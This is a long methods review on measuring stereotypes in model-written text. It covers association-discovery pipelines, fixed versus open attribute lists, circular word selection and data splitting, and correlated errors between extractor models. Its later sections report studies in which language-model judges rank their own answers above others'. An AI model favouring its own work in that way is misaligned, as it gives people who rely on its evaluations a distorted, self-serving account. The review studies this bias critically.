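1. **Generation.** The writer model gets a request for a story of at most ten sentences about, for example, John and Emily at a school. The team used 87 locations in ten categories, such as healthcare and sports. Each version of the two-character prompt produced 8,700 stories for gender, 10,440 for race and 10,440 for religion.
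2. **Concept extraction.** Qwen3-32B lists each character's defining features, then compares its list with the story and corrects or deletes anything the story doesn't support.
3. **Decomposition.** The same model splits compound features, so that *confident public speaker* becomes *confident* and *public speaker*. A second pass catches compounds it missed and removes unnecessary detail.
4. **Merging.** A program computes an embedding for every concept and merges concepts whose cosine similarity passes a threshold of 0.63, such as *engages in friendly banter* and *participates in friendly banter*.
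5. **Association test.** Within each location category, a program looks for concepts that are more common with some groups than with others. Qwen3-32B then removes any that belong to one group by definition, such as *female*.

The association test combines a score with a significance test. The score for concept $Y$ and group $A$ is

$$S(Y,A)=\frac{n_A(Y)-\min_i n_{B_i}(Y)}{N_A}$$

Here $n_A(Y)$ is the number of stories that give the concept to a character from group $A$, and $N_A$ is the number of concept lists for that group. The subtracted term is the count for whichever other group has the concept least often. The concept counts as an association if the score is above zero and a chi-squared test of whether the concept is equally common in all the groups gives a p-value below 0.05.

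The rule works with two groups, but with four it accepts too many words. Suppose each racial group has 600 stories, and *nervous* describes 40 white characters, 35 Asian, 12 Black and 10 Middle Eastern ones. The chi-squared test is clearly significant, and the score for Black characters is 2/600, which is above zero. *Nervous* would therefore count as an association for Black characters, although it is about three times as common for white and Asian ones.

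### How well the steps worked

The researchers checked the steps by hand on samples:

| Step | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concept extraction | 50 stories | Recall 0.986, precision 0.933 |
| Decomposition | The same 50 stories | Accuracy 0.971 |
| Merging | The same 50 stories | Homogeneity 1.00, completeness 0.89 |
| Filtering out exclusive concepts | 100 concepts | Accuracy 98% |

Recall is the share of the relevant concepts that the extractor found, and precision is the share of its concepts that were correct. A homogeneity of 1 means the program never merged concepts with different meanings, while a completeness of 0.89 means it left some equivalent concepts in separate groups.

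These are good results, but the team labelled its own system's output and doesn't report how often the labellers agreed. All 50 stories came from one small writer model, Llama 3.2 3B. For extraction, the labellers judged whether each concept on the model's list was relevant and correct. Those judgments are enough to measure precision, but measuring recall also requires a list of every concept the model should have found, and the paper doesn't describe one. The 98% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 100 concepts were exclusive to a group. If only two were, a filter that never removed anything would also score 98%.

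The filter removes a phrase only if it could not apply to any other group, so *meditates* survives as an association for Buddhists because other people meditate too. In the two-character stories, all ten of the strongest religious associations concern Buddhists, and five of them are *meditates* in different location categories. These count as "bias associations" in the framework, but most readers would call them descriptions of a religious practice.

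### Chance findings

The framework tests every concept at the 0.05 level, and the paper mentions no correction for the number of tests. It also doesn't report the number of concepts tested, so the counts of associations (277 for women and 167 for men in the two-character stories) are hard to judge.

The published average p-values roughly indicate how much of each list could be chance. If no concept were linked to any group, the p-values below 0.05 would be spread about evenly between 0 and 0.05, with an average near 0.025. In stories with one character, the average was 0.024 for the 113 male associations and 0.020 for the 169 female ones, so much of the gender list could be chance. For the four religions, the average was about 0.010, so those lists contain many more real differences.

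The scores also look wrong. Each gender has at most 1,200 concept lists in a location category, and a difference of fewer than four stories can't reach significance, so no gender association should score below 0.0033. But the reported mean for men in the one-character stories is 0.0018. The team may have divided by a larger number than $N_A$, such as the total number of concepts. If so, the real differences are bigger than the reported scores.

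The strongest associations are more convincing, but they depend on the prompt. When Llama 3.2 3B wrote about a man and a woman together, it often described women as *nervous* or *anxious* and men as *supportive*. When it wrote about one person at a time, the word most strongly associated with women was *determined*. The two prompts would give an auditor very different pictures of the model.

### Fixed categories, open answers

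An auditor can reduce the number of tests by deciding in advance which kinds of attribute to collect. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, did this for models that accept images as well as text. Such models often refused earlier tests that involved guessing things about a person in a photo. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined at least 81% of the prompts from each of four benchmarks. Hirota and colleagues instead attached a face as the user's own photo and asked for a story about an imaginary person, and none of the models refused.

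The prompt requires the story to state details such as the character's job, education, field of study, family situation and personality. Qwen3-32B then copies these details into a form without seeing the photo or any description of the user. The form has fixed categories but allows any answer, so a character can have any job.

The score measures how unevenly each answer, such as *mechanic*, is distributed across groups of users, based on the number of stories for each group that contain it. It is the demographic representation score of Görge and colleagues divided by its maximum, so it runs from 0 to 1. If 30 of the 40 stories containing *mechanic* are for male users, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25 and the score is 0.5, which the paper reports as 50. Scores are averaged over the answers in each category, and then over the categories.

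Across 20 models, with 500 photos per group, gender scores ranged from 14 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 48 for InternVL3.5-14B, an open-weight model. Race scores ranged from 17 to 28. Some examples are blatant, such as GPT-4o writing about a mechanic for a male user and a nurse for a female one.

The scores are hard to interpret because even an unbiased model would score above zero. A job that occurs in only one story always scores 100, since one group has all of it. With two equally likely groups, a job that occurs four times scores 38 on average by chance alone, and one that occurs 100 times scores 8. The average weights rare and common answers equally, so a model that produces more unusual jobs gets a higher bias score. Shuffling the group labels and recomputing the score would show how much of it is due to chance, but Hirota and colleagues don't report this baseline.

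### Replacing the extractor

Hirota and colleagues also tested whether the results depended on using Qwen3-32B to extract the attributes. They had two other models extract attributes from the same stories, then correlated the writer models' new scores with the original ones. With Qwen3.5-27B, the correlation was 0.99 for gender bias and 0.97 for racial bias. With a small Nemotron model from Nvidia, it was 0.99 and 0.96.

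The choice among these three extractors therefore hardly affects which writer models look more biased. As with the four courses of Peng and colleagues, a high correlation doesn't show that the scores themselves are close. It also doesn't show that the extractions are correct, because different models can make the same mistakes. The task was also easy, since the prompt told the writer model to state every attribute explicitly. An extractor that has to infer a character's traits from ordinary prose could make more mistakes.

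The paper also reports that Qwen3-32B agreed with people in 97 of 100 cases, but on a different task. The writer models explained terms such as *entropy* to different users, and Qwen3-32B judged which of two explanations used more technical language. The paper's discussion of limitations cites the 97% to defend both uses of Qwen3-32B, but the figure supports only the comparison of explanations. The paper reports no human check of the extracted story attributes.

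### StereoTales: a closed list and a panel of raters

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) restricts both the attributes and their values. It uses 19 attributes, such as religion, income and housing, with 79 possible values in total. Each prompt specifies one value for the main character ("a person with a low income") and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview, and leaves the rest to the writer model. 23 models wrote about 650,000 stories in ten languages.

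Three small models from OpenAI and Google then fill in all 19 attributes for each story. They have to choose from the list or answer "unknown", and they may not infer one attribute from another. The majority answer counts, and if there is no majority, the attribute is marked "unknown". The researchers checked 30 English and French stories themselves, but none in the other eight languages. On average, the models agreed with them on 86.5% of the attributes, answered "unknown" where the researchers saw a value on 8.7%, and gave a different value on 4.8%. For immigration status and for professional field, the models gave a different value in 13.3% of cases.

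The statistics are more careful than in the Bias Association Discovery Framework. For each writer model, a first test asks whether one attribute depends on another at all, for example whether religion varies with income. Only pairs with at least a medium-sized effect go on to a second test, which looks for the particular values responsible. Both tests correct for the number of comparisons. An association must also have a lift of at least 2:

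$$\operatorname{Lift}(a,b)=\frac{P(B=b\mid A=a)}{P(B=b)}$$

Lift is the share of characters with value $b$ in stories whose prompt fixed value $a$, divided by their share in all the stories. Jewish characters had a lift of 8.8 in stories about people in business, finance or law, and the association appeared in 12 of the 23 models.

The threshold removes trivial differences, but it also makes associations with common values impossible to detect. About 60% of the characters in GPT-5.4's stories were women. Even if every administrative assistant it wrote about were a woman, the lift would be only 1/0.6, or 1.67, which is below the threshold. Rare values, by contrast, can produce very high lifts. The highest lift on the project's list of harmful associations, 116.7, links children to asexuality in a single model, which looks more like an extraction error than a stereotype.

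### Who decides what is harmful

A statistical association may be a stereotype, a fact or both. Le Jeune and colleagues asked 247 people in the UK to rate 50 associations each, with about eight ratings per association. The raters saw a plain description of the pattern, not the stories. They marked on a five-point scale how far they agreed that it "reinforces a harmful stereotype", and an association counts as harmful if its median rating is 4 or more. They also answered a separate question about whether the pattern was common in real life.

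Pooling all languages gave 784 associations, of which 118 met this standard. Each model produced between 20 and 45 of them. All 23 models wrote stories in which non-binary characters worked in the arts, and the raters considered this association harmful. They did not object to stories in which pensioners were retired or farmers lived in the countryside.

Le Jeune and colleagues call the threshold conservative, but a divided panel of eight raters can meet it. The link between rural life and retirement counts as harmful with an average rating of 2.9, which is below the neutral point of the scale. Five ratings of 4 and three of 1 would produce this result. The panel was also 90% white and lived in one country, so it may have missed stereotypes familiar elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge this and published the data so that other panels can rate the same associations.

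Using models as raters would cost less than using people, but the models would count different associations as harmful. When the 23 writer models rated the same associations, their average ratings correlated with people's at 0.64. They rated stereotypes about religion, income, education and immigration as less harmful than people did, and stereotypes about gender as more harmful.

### Fixed sets or open discovery

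The best argument for collecting attributes from model outputs is that a model can pass a fixed test and still produce stereotypes the test doesn't cover. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ, the question-answering benchmark, but its stories linked Jewish characters to finance and Christians to a basic education. Also, about half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages, so a translated English list would probably miss many of them.

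An audit that fixes its attributes in advance can find only associations with those attributes. StereoTales could not have found that a model portrays women as *anxious*, because personality is not among its 19 attributes, and it has no category for caste. The Bias Association Discovery Framework can find almost any trait, but it has to test far more concepts, so it needs a larger correction for chance results. A career and family test with fixed word sets makes one comparison, so a p-value of 0.01 needs no such correction. If a program tests 5,000 concepts that have no link to any group, about 50 will have p-values of 0.01 or lower by chance.

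Open discovery also needs far more text. StereoTales cost about $5,600, half of it for extraction. A company can afford that, but someone with one lesson to check can only use a fixed list or extract attributes from the lesson. Fixed sets also make it easier to compare models or track one model over time, because the words stay the same. Two runs of open discovery may produce different concepts, and the number of associations can change with the prompt or the merging threshold even if the model's behaviour doesn't.

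Fixed sets still require a judgement about harm. Whoever put *career* and *family* on opposite sides of a test decided beforehand that a link between women and family was worth measuring. With open discovery, people make that decision after seeing the results, and they can disagree about each association.

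## Why choosing words from the text being scored can create or distort a result

An auditor who takes a word set from a text and then scores the same text uses the data twice. Suppose a lesson calls its only German student practical. *Practical* goes on the German list because the lesson links the two, and the test then measures that same link. A positive score therefore partly reflects the rule for choosing the words. This is circular selection, which statisticians also call circular analysis or double dipping.

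The problem can arise whether people or a model choose the words. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) describe it in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* for codebooks, the rules that social scientists use to sort documents into categories. Researchers usually read some of the documents before they write the rules. If they then apply the rules to the same documents, they can mistake noise for a real effect, whether a program or a team of students does the sorting. Peng and colleagues had both GPT-4o and their annotators take words from the lessons under audit. Circular selection would affect both sets of scores, so comparing them can't reveal it.

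Experienced scientists make this mistake too. For *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) checked 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 42% of the papers, and another 14% gave too little detail to judge. The distortion may be small or affect only a minor result, so they did not conclude that all of these papers were wrong.

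### Forty words with no real association

The size of the effect is easiest to see from the attribute words. Define the lean of an attribute word $a$ as its average similarity to the X words minus its average similarity to the Y words:

$$\ell(a)=\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}\cos(\vec x,\vec a)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}\cos(\vec y,\vec a)$$

Rearranging the averages in the WEAT formula gives

$$\bar s_X-\bar s_Y=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\ell(a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\ell(b)$$

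The left side is the gap that WEAT divides by a standard deviation to get the effect size. This gap is largest when an auditor puts the words with the highest leans in A and those with the lowest in B.

Suppose 40 candidate words have no true link to either group. Their measured leans differ only through noise, such as which sentences happened to be in the text. If the noise follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, the five highest leans will average about 1.6 and the five lowest about −1.6. The expected gap between these two sets is therefore about 3.2, although no word has a real association. On fresh text from the same source, the same ten words would have new noise and an expected gap of zero.

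Ten words chosen without looking at the leans would also produce a gap by chance, but its standard deviation would be only 0.63. The gap from circular selection is five times that, and it grows with the number of words searched. With 400 candidates, it would be about 5.1.

If the words do have real associations, circular selection exaggerates them. The table assumes that the true leans also follow a normal curve around zero.

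| Standard deviation of the true leans | Expected gap on the same text | Expected gap on fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no real associations) | 3.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 10.1 | 9.1 |

Half of the measured gap is spurious when real associations are as large as the noise, but only a tenth is spurious when they are three times as large as the noise.

Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, found the same pattern in simulations. They picked the highest of several noisy measurements and computed an ordinary 90% confidence interval for its true value. The interval should contain the true value 90% of the time. It did in 89% of simulations with a strong signal and 78% with a medium one, but in fewer than 1% with no signal. Circular selection therefore distorts results most when there is little or no bias to find.

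### Why the permutation test doesn't help

WEAT's permutation test reshuffles the target words between the groups but keeps the attribute sets fixed. In the forty-word example, the auditor chose the attribute words to suit the real division of the names, not the reshuffled ones, so the real division nearly always scores much higher.

Suppose each group has eight target words and every cosine is independent noise. The effect size would then average about 1.5, and the p-value would usually be below 0.001. This result is correct for this text, where these ten words do separate these names unusually well. But the words were chosen because they do, so the result is no evidence that the association exists anywhere else.

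According to Kriegeskorte and colleagues, a valid test on the same data would have to estimate how often someone searching pure noise in the same way would find an effect this strong. The ordinary permutation test does not account for the search.

Some methodologists think warnings about double dipping go too far. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) argues that researchers may use one result to form a hypothesis and then test it on the same data, if the second result is independent of the first. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, also accept selection from the same data if the selection criterion and the result would be independent when there is no real effect. The forty-word example fails this condition because the WEAT gap is an average of the leans the auditor used to choose the words.

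### When the distortion may be small

A language model that reads a lesson lists the traits the text gives each person, rather than ranking words by their leans. A lesson can call someone practical even if the embeddings of *German* and *practical* are not especially close. The inflation depends on how strongly the noise in the selection correlates with the noise in the score. If that correlation is $r$, the expected gap in the forty-word example is $3.2\,r$, or about 1.0 when $r$ is 0.3. There appears to be no published estimate of $r$ for extraction by a language model, so the usual size of the inflation is unknown.

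A selection criterion that is related to the test, but not identical to it, can also distort a result. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They selected the part of the brain where A exceeded D, and then tested whether A exceeded B there. The test should have given about 5 false positives in 100 simulations, but it gave 20. Noise that raised the response to A made a location more likely to be selected, and the same noise then made A look stronger than B.

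Two of the lesson scores reported by Peng and colleagues are negative and none is above 0.25, so extraction doesn't automatically produce a large positive result. It could still have raised these scores from even lower values. But if the sentences for the CEAT calculation came from outside the lessons, accidents of wording in a lesson could not have inflated its score.

Selecting words from the text can also be legitimate if the auditor only wants to describe one document. If a lesson describes its Chinese student as disciplined, that is a fact about the lesson and involves no sampling error. The auditor can list such words and quote the sentences that contain them, but a p-value adds nothing. In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, 2010), five researchers with differing views reached a similar position. They agreed that nobody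 should base a statistical inference on circular selection, but that exploratory results are acceptable with a clear warning. They disagreed on whether to publish circular effect sizes.

Even purely descriptive scores are hard to compare across lessons when each lesson is tested with its own word sets. Using one list for the whole collection solves this problem, but if the list comes from that same collection, changing one document can change the codebook (here, the word list), and with it the measurement of every other document, as Egami and colleagues point out.

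### Words that are not in the text

Extraction can also hide a bias. A word that doesn't occur in the text is unlikely to enter the sets, especially if the prompt forbids inferred terms, as Peng and colleagues' prompt does. Suppose a history of computing mentions no women. The model finds no female target words, so the audit doesn't test for gender bias, although the absence of women may be the most important bias in the text. A fixed list of female terms couldn't produce a meaningful association score from that text either, but the auditor would see that none of the terms occurred.

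Missing traits are harder to notice. If a writer model produces 50 biographies of Nigerian engineers and none mentions an invention or a patent, the words extracted from them will include none for inventiveness. Comparing them with biographies of German engineers might reveal the gap, but only if the auditor thought to include those.

Fixing the lists in advance is the only remedy for circular selection that solves this problem by itself. An auditor who extracts words should therefore also count how often the text mentions each group on an independent list.

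### Choosing and scoring on separate text

The simplest remedy is to choose the words from one half of the documents and score only the other half. Egami and colleagues recommend this for codebooks. Neufeld and colleagues note that it works with any method of selection, even an informal one, so either a person or a prompted model can choose the words.

Data have to be split before anything is selected from them. Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed why using brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant, depending on the task. They selected brain locations using all the scans, then divided the scans into a training half and a test half. A program trained on the first half identified both the type of object and the task with over 90% accuracy in the second. It did equally well when they replaced the scans with random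 numbers. When they selected the locations without using the test half, accuracy for the task fell to chance, which showed that the earlier selection had created that result. Accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% but remained significant, so the earlier selection had exaggerated a real effect.

Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues agreed that conclusions about a population need different people in each half of the data, while conclusions about the people studied need only separate measurements of them. By the same reasoning, an auditor who wants to judge a writer model should put each lesson entirely in one half or the other. Two halves of one lesson share the same characters and plot, so they can only support a conclusion about that lesson.

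Splitting the text reduces statistical power. Suppose the true leans have a standard deviation of 1, as in the middle row of the table. Halving the text doubles the variance of the noise, so the auditor chooses slightly worse words, with an expected true gap of 1.8 instead of 2.3. The score from the second half has a standard error of about 0.9, so a two-sided test at the 0.05 level would miss this real difference nearly half the time. Swapping the halves and averaging the two scores recovers some of the lost power, but the auditor must select words from each half and ends up with two word lists.

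Splitting also fails if the chosen words are too rare. Neufeld and colleagues give the extreme case of one measurement per candidate, where using it to select a candidate leaves no data for the test. A phrase that occurs once in a lesson has the same problem, because it can't be in both halves.

For machine-written text, an auditor with access to the writer model can avoid most of these drawbacks by using the same prompts to generate a second batch of lessons. New text is much cheaper than new brain scans. The auditor can use the second batch to test a claim about the model, but not to test whether a particular lesson from the first batch is biased.

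Scoring the words on an unrelated corpus, such as Reddit comments, also removes the circularity, but the score then no longer describes the lesson.

### Fixing the lists before scoring

An auditor who fixes the word sets without looking at the text can test all of the text, and the ordinary permutation test works as intended. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* took its male and female terms from Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan. It used Gemini 3 Flash to draft job postings around agentic or communal keywords, then checked the drafts against word lists published in 2011. No one chose a word or a posting because it scored well, so circular selection does not explain the large effect sizes. Because the postings are artificial, the result shows how the embedding models represent agentic language but is weak evidence of how often real employers use it.

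A fixed list can also miss a bias that the text expresses in other words. Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*, describe a similar problem in recordings of brain activity. In two very similar experiments by the same team, one response peaked about 200 milliseconds later in the second experiment than in the first. A researcher who used the first experiment's time window to analyze the second would have missed the peak.

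They recommend choosing the window from the average of all the recordings, regardless of condition. The choice is then based on the data but does not favour a difference between conditions. Each recording must count equally, because averaging each condition separately and then averaging the results can inflate false positives when one condition has more recordings than another.

An auditor could adapt this idea by replacing every name, pronoun and nationality in the lessons with a neutral placeholder before extraction. The extractor model would list all the traits, and the auditor would sort them by meaning, for example into words for independence and words for cooperation. The auditor would then restore the names and score the text. This prevents lists such as "traits of the German student", but it fails if other details reveal the groups. No one appears to have tested it on word sets.

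### Repeating the selection inside the test

The remaining option is to use all the text for both steps and repeat the word search within the permutation test. For each reshuffled division of the target words, the program chooses the attribute words again by the same rule and records the new gap. In the forty-word example, the reshuffled divisions would also produce gaps of about 3.2, so the real gap would no longer look unusual.

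Swinger and colleagues did this with their 10,000 random rotations. Their selection rule was a formula, so a computer could repeat it cheaply.

Repeating a language model's extraction takes more work. For each reshuffle, the auditor would have to swap the groups between characters in the lessons, change names and pronouns to match, and rerun the extraction prompt. Reshuffling 50 lessons 1,000 times would require 50,000 calls to the model. This method also needs many characters from each group. Still, a model can repeat the task without remembering its earlier answers, which a human annotator can't do.

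Statisticians have derived exact corrections that need no repetition, but these require a mathematical description of the selection rule, which doesn't exist for a prompt or a reader's judgement. Neufeld and colleagues add that such corrections can give extremely wide confidence intervals when the selected candidate only narrowly beat the others. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) explains that exact corrections, like data splitting, use part of the information to choose the question and only the rest to answer it.

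## When the same kind of model writes the text and chooses the words

Choosing words from half of the documents and scoring the other half removes errors due to chance. Errors that the writer model and the extractor model share remain, because they affect both halves in the same way. For example, if both models treat a stereotype as an ordinary way to describe someone, the writer model will put it in the text and the extractor model may leave it off the list.

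### Who made the models

| Arrangement | What the two models share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One model does both jobs | Everything | Possibly the lesson audit by Peng and colleagues, who do not name the writer model |
| Two models from one family | A developer, and probably much of their training | Qwen3-32B extracts from stories by Qwen3-8B |
| Models from two developers | Large amounts of the same public text | Qwen3-32B extracts from stories by Llama models |

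The two Qwen3-32B examples come from *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*. Its human check covered only Llama stories, so it did not measure how well Qwen3-32B extracts traits from its own family's writing. Yao and colleagues found no notable bias in course materials written by GPT-4o-mini. If they kept GPT-4o as the extractor, they also used two models from one family.

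The embedding model is a third possible source of the same associations, because it affects the score and, in an audit with retrieval, the choice of passages. Peng and colleagues used OpenAI embeddings for the search and OpenAI's GPT-4o for the extraction, and the writer model may also have come from OpenAI.

### One passage through both steps

Suppose a model writes this passage for a lesson on tutoring:

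> Grace Mensah, who comes from Ghana, thanked her tutor after every session and worked through the exercises in order. Jonas Weber, who comes from Germany, asked why the exercises came in that order and suggested a better one.

Both students do well, but a careful reader would list *grateful* and *obedient* for Grace, the Ghanaian student, and *questioning* and *inventive* for Jonas, the German one.

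An extractor model has to separate traits from events. If its training text often shows African students thanking their teachers, the model may treat the thanks as background detail. The passage never uses the word *grateful*, so a rule against inferred terms makes the model more likely to omit it. The model might instead list *diligent* and *methodical* for Grace, which are both defensible but don't capture the stereotype.

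The effect on the score depends on each word's lean, which is positive here if the word is closer to the Ghanaian target words than to the German ones. The leans below are invented.

| List for Grace | Leans | Average | Gap from Jonas's list (average −0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader: *grateful*, *obedient* | 0.08, 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Extractor: *diligent*, *methodical* | 0.02, 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

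The gap falls by more than half. The effect size may fall by less, because its denominator shrinks too. Comparing the two word lists would therefore reveal the omission more reliably than comparing the two scores.

A stereotype in the embedding model can instead raise the score. If the model places *Ghanaian* close to *grateful*, any list that contains *grateful* scores higher, even if the lesson barely connects the two. The same stereotype can lower the score through the extractor, so the two errors may partly cancel out, and the final score doesn't show whether they did.

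This is a hypothesis about extraction. A model can write a stereotype in one task and still identify it in another, particularly when the prompt asks for stereotypes. In StereoTales, for example, the models that wrote the text also rated associations for harm, and their ratings partly matched people's.

### What a second opinion is worth

An auditor who suspects an omission might run another model and get the same list. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that such agreement adds no justification. They distinguish tools that observe the world, such as a database query, from tools that generate statements, such as a language model. When a second model approves the first model's statement, its approval is another generated statement and adds no new observation. The justification is therefore circular, even if the second model is stronger.

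Their argument is conceptual, with no experiments, and it is too strong for word extraction. An extractor takes its words from the lesson, which is evidence, so an auditor can check any word on the list against a sentence in the lesson. The argument applies better to missing words. If two models agree that a passage contains no stereotype, there is no particular sentence to check, so someone has to reread the passage.

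How much a second model helps with missing words depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. If each misses a share $p$ of the relevant words, and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

If each model misses 20% of the words ($p=0.2$) and the misses are independent, both models miss 4% of the words, so the second recovers 80% of what the first missed. If the misses have a correlation of 0.8, both models miss 16.8% of the words, and the second recovers only 16% of what the first missed.

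No one appears to have measured this correlation for word extraction. In other tasks it is often high:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from one developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, so progress in accuracy may not make a second opinion more independent.
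- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and the paper concludes that three models tell a user only slightly more than one. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people, but takes that range from earlier research. Any two forecasters err in the same direction when an event surprises them both, so a fair comparison would need people's forecasts on the same questions.
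- *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had people and models label 90 items from paper abstracts. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two leading models from different companies reached 0.60, and every pair of models agreed more than any model did with a person.

The labelling study is the clearest warning for an auditor, because someone who checked one model against the other would have concluded that the labels were fairly reliable. But the study does not show that the models were wrong, because the task may have had no clear right answers. The two human annotators, one of them a professional team, reached a kappa of only 0.17 with each other.

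### Models that judge their own answers

The nearest evidence on models that handle their own writing comes from judging, in which a model scores or ranks answers, rather than from word extraction. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent medical study. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked in practice. Every model then ranked all eight answers to each question, which were shown in random order with authorship hidden.

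A model that ranks its own answers first may simply write the best answers. The study therefore held each answer fixed and changed only the judge. If $r_k$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives an answer, and judge $j$ is the model that wrote it, the measure is

$$D=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{k\ne j}r_k-r_j$$

The first term is the average rank from the seven other judges. If they place an answer fifth on average and its own model places it third, $D$ is 2. $D$ averaged 1.22 positions, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.18 to 1.26. All eight models ranked their own answers higher on average than the other judges did, by between 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

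| Variation | Average self-preference (positions) |
|---|---|
| Main test, with five scoring criteria | 1.22 |
| No criteria, 100 questions | 1.26 |
| Names of the models shown, 200 questions | 1.15 |
| Names hidden, the same 200 questions | 1.24 |
| Simulated conversations with patients | 0.53 to 0.62 |

Hiding the names made almost no difference, so the models must have responded to something in the answers, such as style or medical content. An auditor therefore can't solve the problem by removing the writer model's name from a lesson.

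The study also bears on the choice between two models from one family. Judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average mixes a model's own answer with its sibling's, so it cannot separate the two preferences. But if both figures are plain averages, a rough split is possible. Let $o$ be the advantage a model gives its own answer, and $s$ the advantage it gives its sibling's, both relative to judges from other families. Then

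$$o-\frac{s}{7}=1.22,\qquad \frac{o+s}{2}=1.27$$

which gives about 1.39 for $o$ and 1.16 for $s$. On these numbers, replacing a model with its sibling would remove only a small part of the preference.

The other judges in the study are also language models, and the physicians have not finished reviewing the answers. A preference common to all eight models would cancel out of $D$. The 1.22 positions therefore measure how much the models differ from each other, but not how far they all differ from doctors.

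Two studies with human ratings found a similar effect in some models. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) asked trained annotators to rate 5,364 answers by nine models, then tested whether models scored their own answers higher than the human ratings would predict. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, and judges from both families also favoured other models in their own family. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than predicted. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) found that a model rated its own feedback to programming students higher than three researchers did, although the researchers also thought its feedback was better on average than the teaching assistants'.

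### How much of it is really self-preference?

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies confused self-preference with uncertainty. A judge model that got a question wrong is probably also unsure how to judge answers to it, and may vote for a wrong answer regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, they replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how much the judge's vote changed.

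On general instructions, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average vote of 39.1% and other models' inferior answers about 32.3%, so only 6.8 percentage points depended on who wrote them. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. Some larger models still clearly favoured their own answers.

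Uncertainty could also explain part of the medical results. An unsure judge ranks answers more randomly, which moves them towards the middle of the list. The Qwen models wrote the weakest answers, so ranking more randomly would raise those answers and make the models appear to favour their own work. Uncertainty can't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Terra. Its answers were already above the middle, and it still ranked them 2.22 positions higher than the other judges did.

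In the control used by Roytburg and colleagues, the substitute answers came from other language models. If all models accept the same wrong answers, the judges will favor the substitutes as much as the originals, and the subtraction will remove this shared error from the result. For an audit, this means that a small remainder shows that authorship matters little, but the judges may still all be wrong in the same way.

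### A preference that models share

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed an experiment that Laurito and colleagues published in 2025 and found direct evidence of a shared preference. Five models each wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same models then chose between each of these descriptions and one written by a person. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

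To look for an additional preference for a model's own text, Żatuchin fitted

$$y_{ij}=\mu+a_i+b_j+\gamma\,[i=j]+e_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is how often model $j$ chose text by model $i$ over the human text. The term $a_i$ allows for writers whose text appeals to every model, and $b_j$ for models that choose machine-written text unusually often. The premium for a model's own text, after accounting for both, is $\gamma$. It was 0.019, or about two percentage points, with a 95% interval of −0.008 to 0.046. Of the 120 possible ways to match choosers with writers, 17 gave a premium at least as large, so the result could easily be chance.

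The experiment had enough data to detect a five-point premium, but not a premium of two or three points. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and only two come from the same developer. Żatuchin also declares a competing interest as the owner of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

The medical study and this one are compatible. In the experiment by Laurito and colleagues, every description of a product drew on the same facts, so the texts differed mainly in style. A medical answer also contains a treatment recommendation, and a model that recommends a treatment in its own answers will tend to rank other answers recommending it highly. Żatuchin makes a similar point about an older experiment with four models, where the premium for a model's own text was about 15 points and text by a sibling model gained almost as much. A stereotype in a lesson is more like a recommendation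 than a style, so an own-model effect on extraction is still possible even if models don't favor their own prose.

Models from different developers also write some of the same stereotypes. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to write persuasive messages to recipients who differed only in gender, such as a "female coworker" and a "male coworker". In general, messages to women were warmer, more polite and more focused on relationships, while messages to men were more direct and more focused on achievement.

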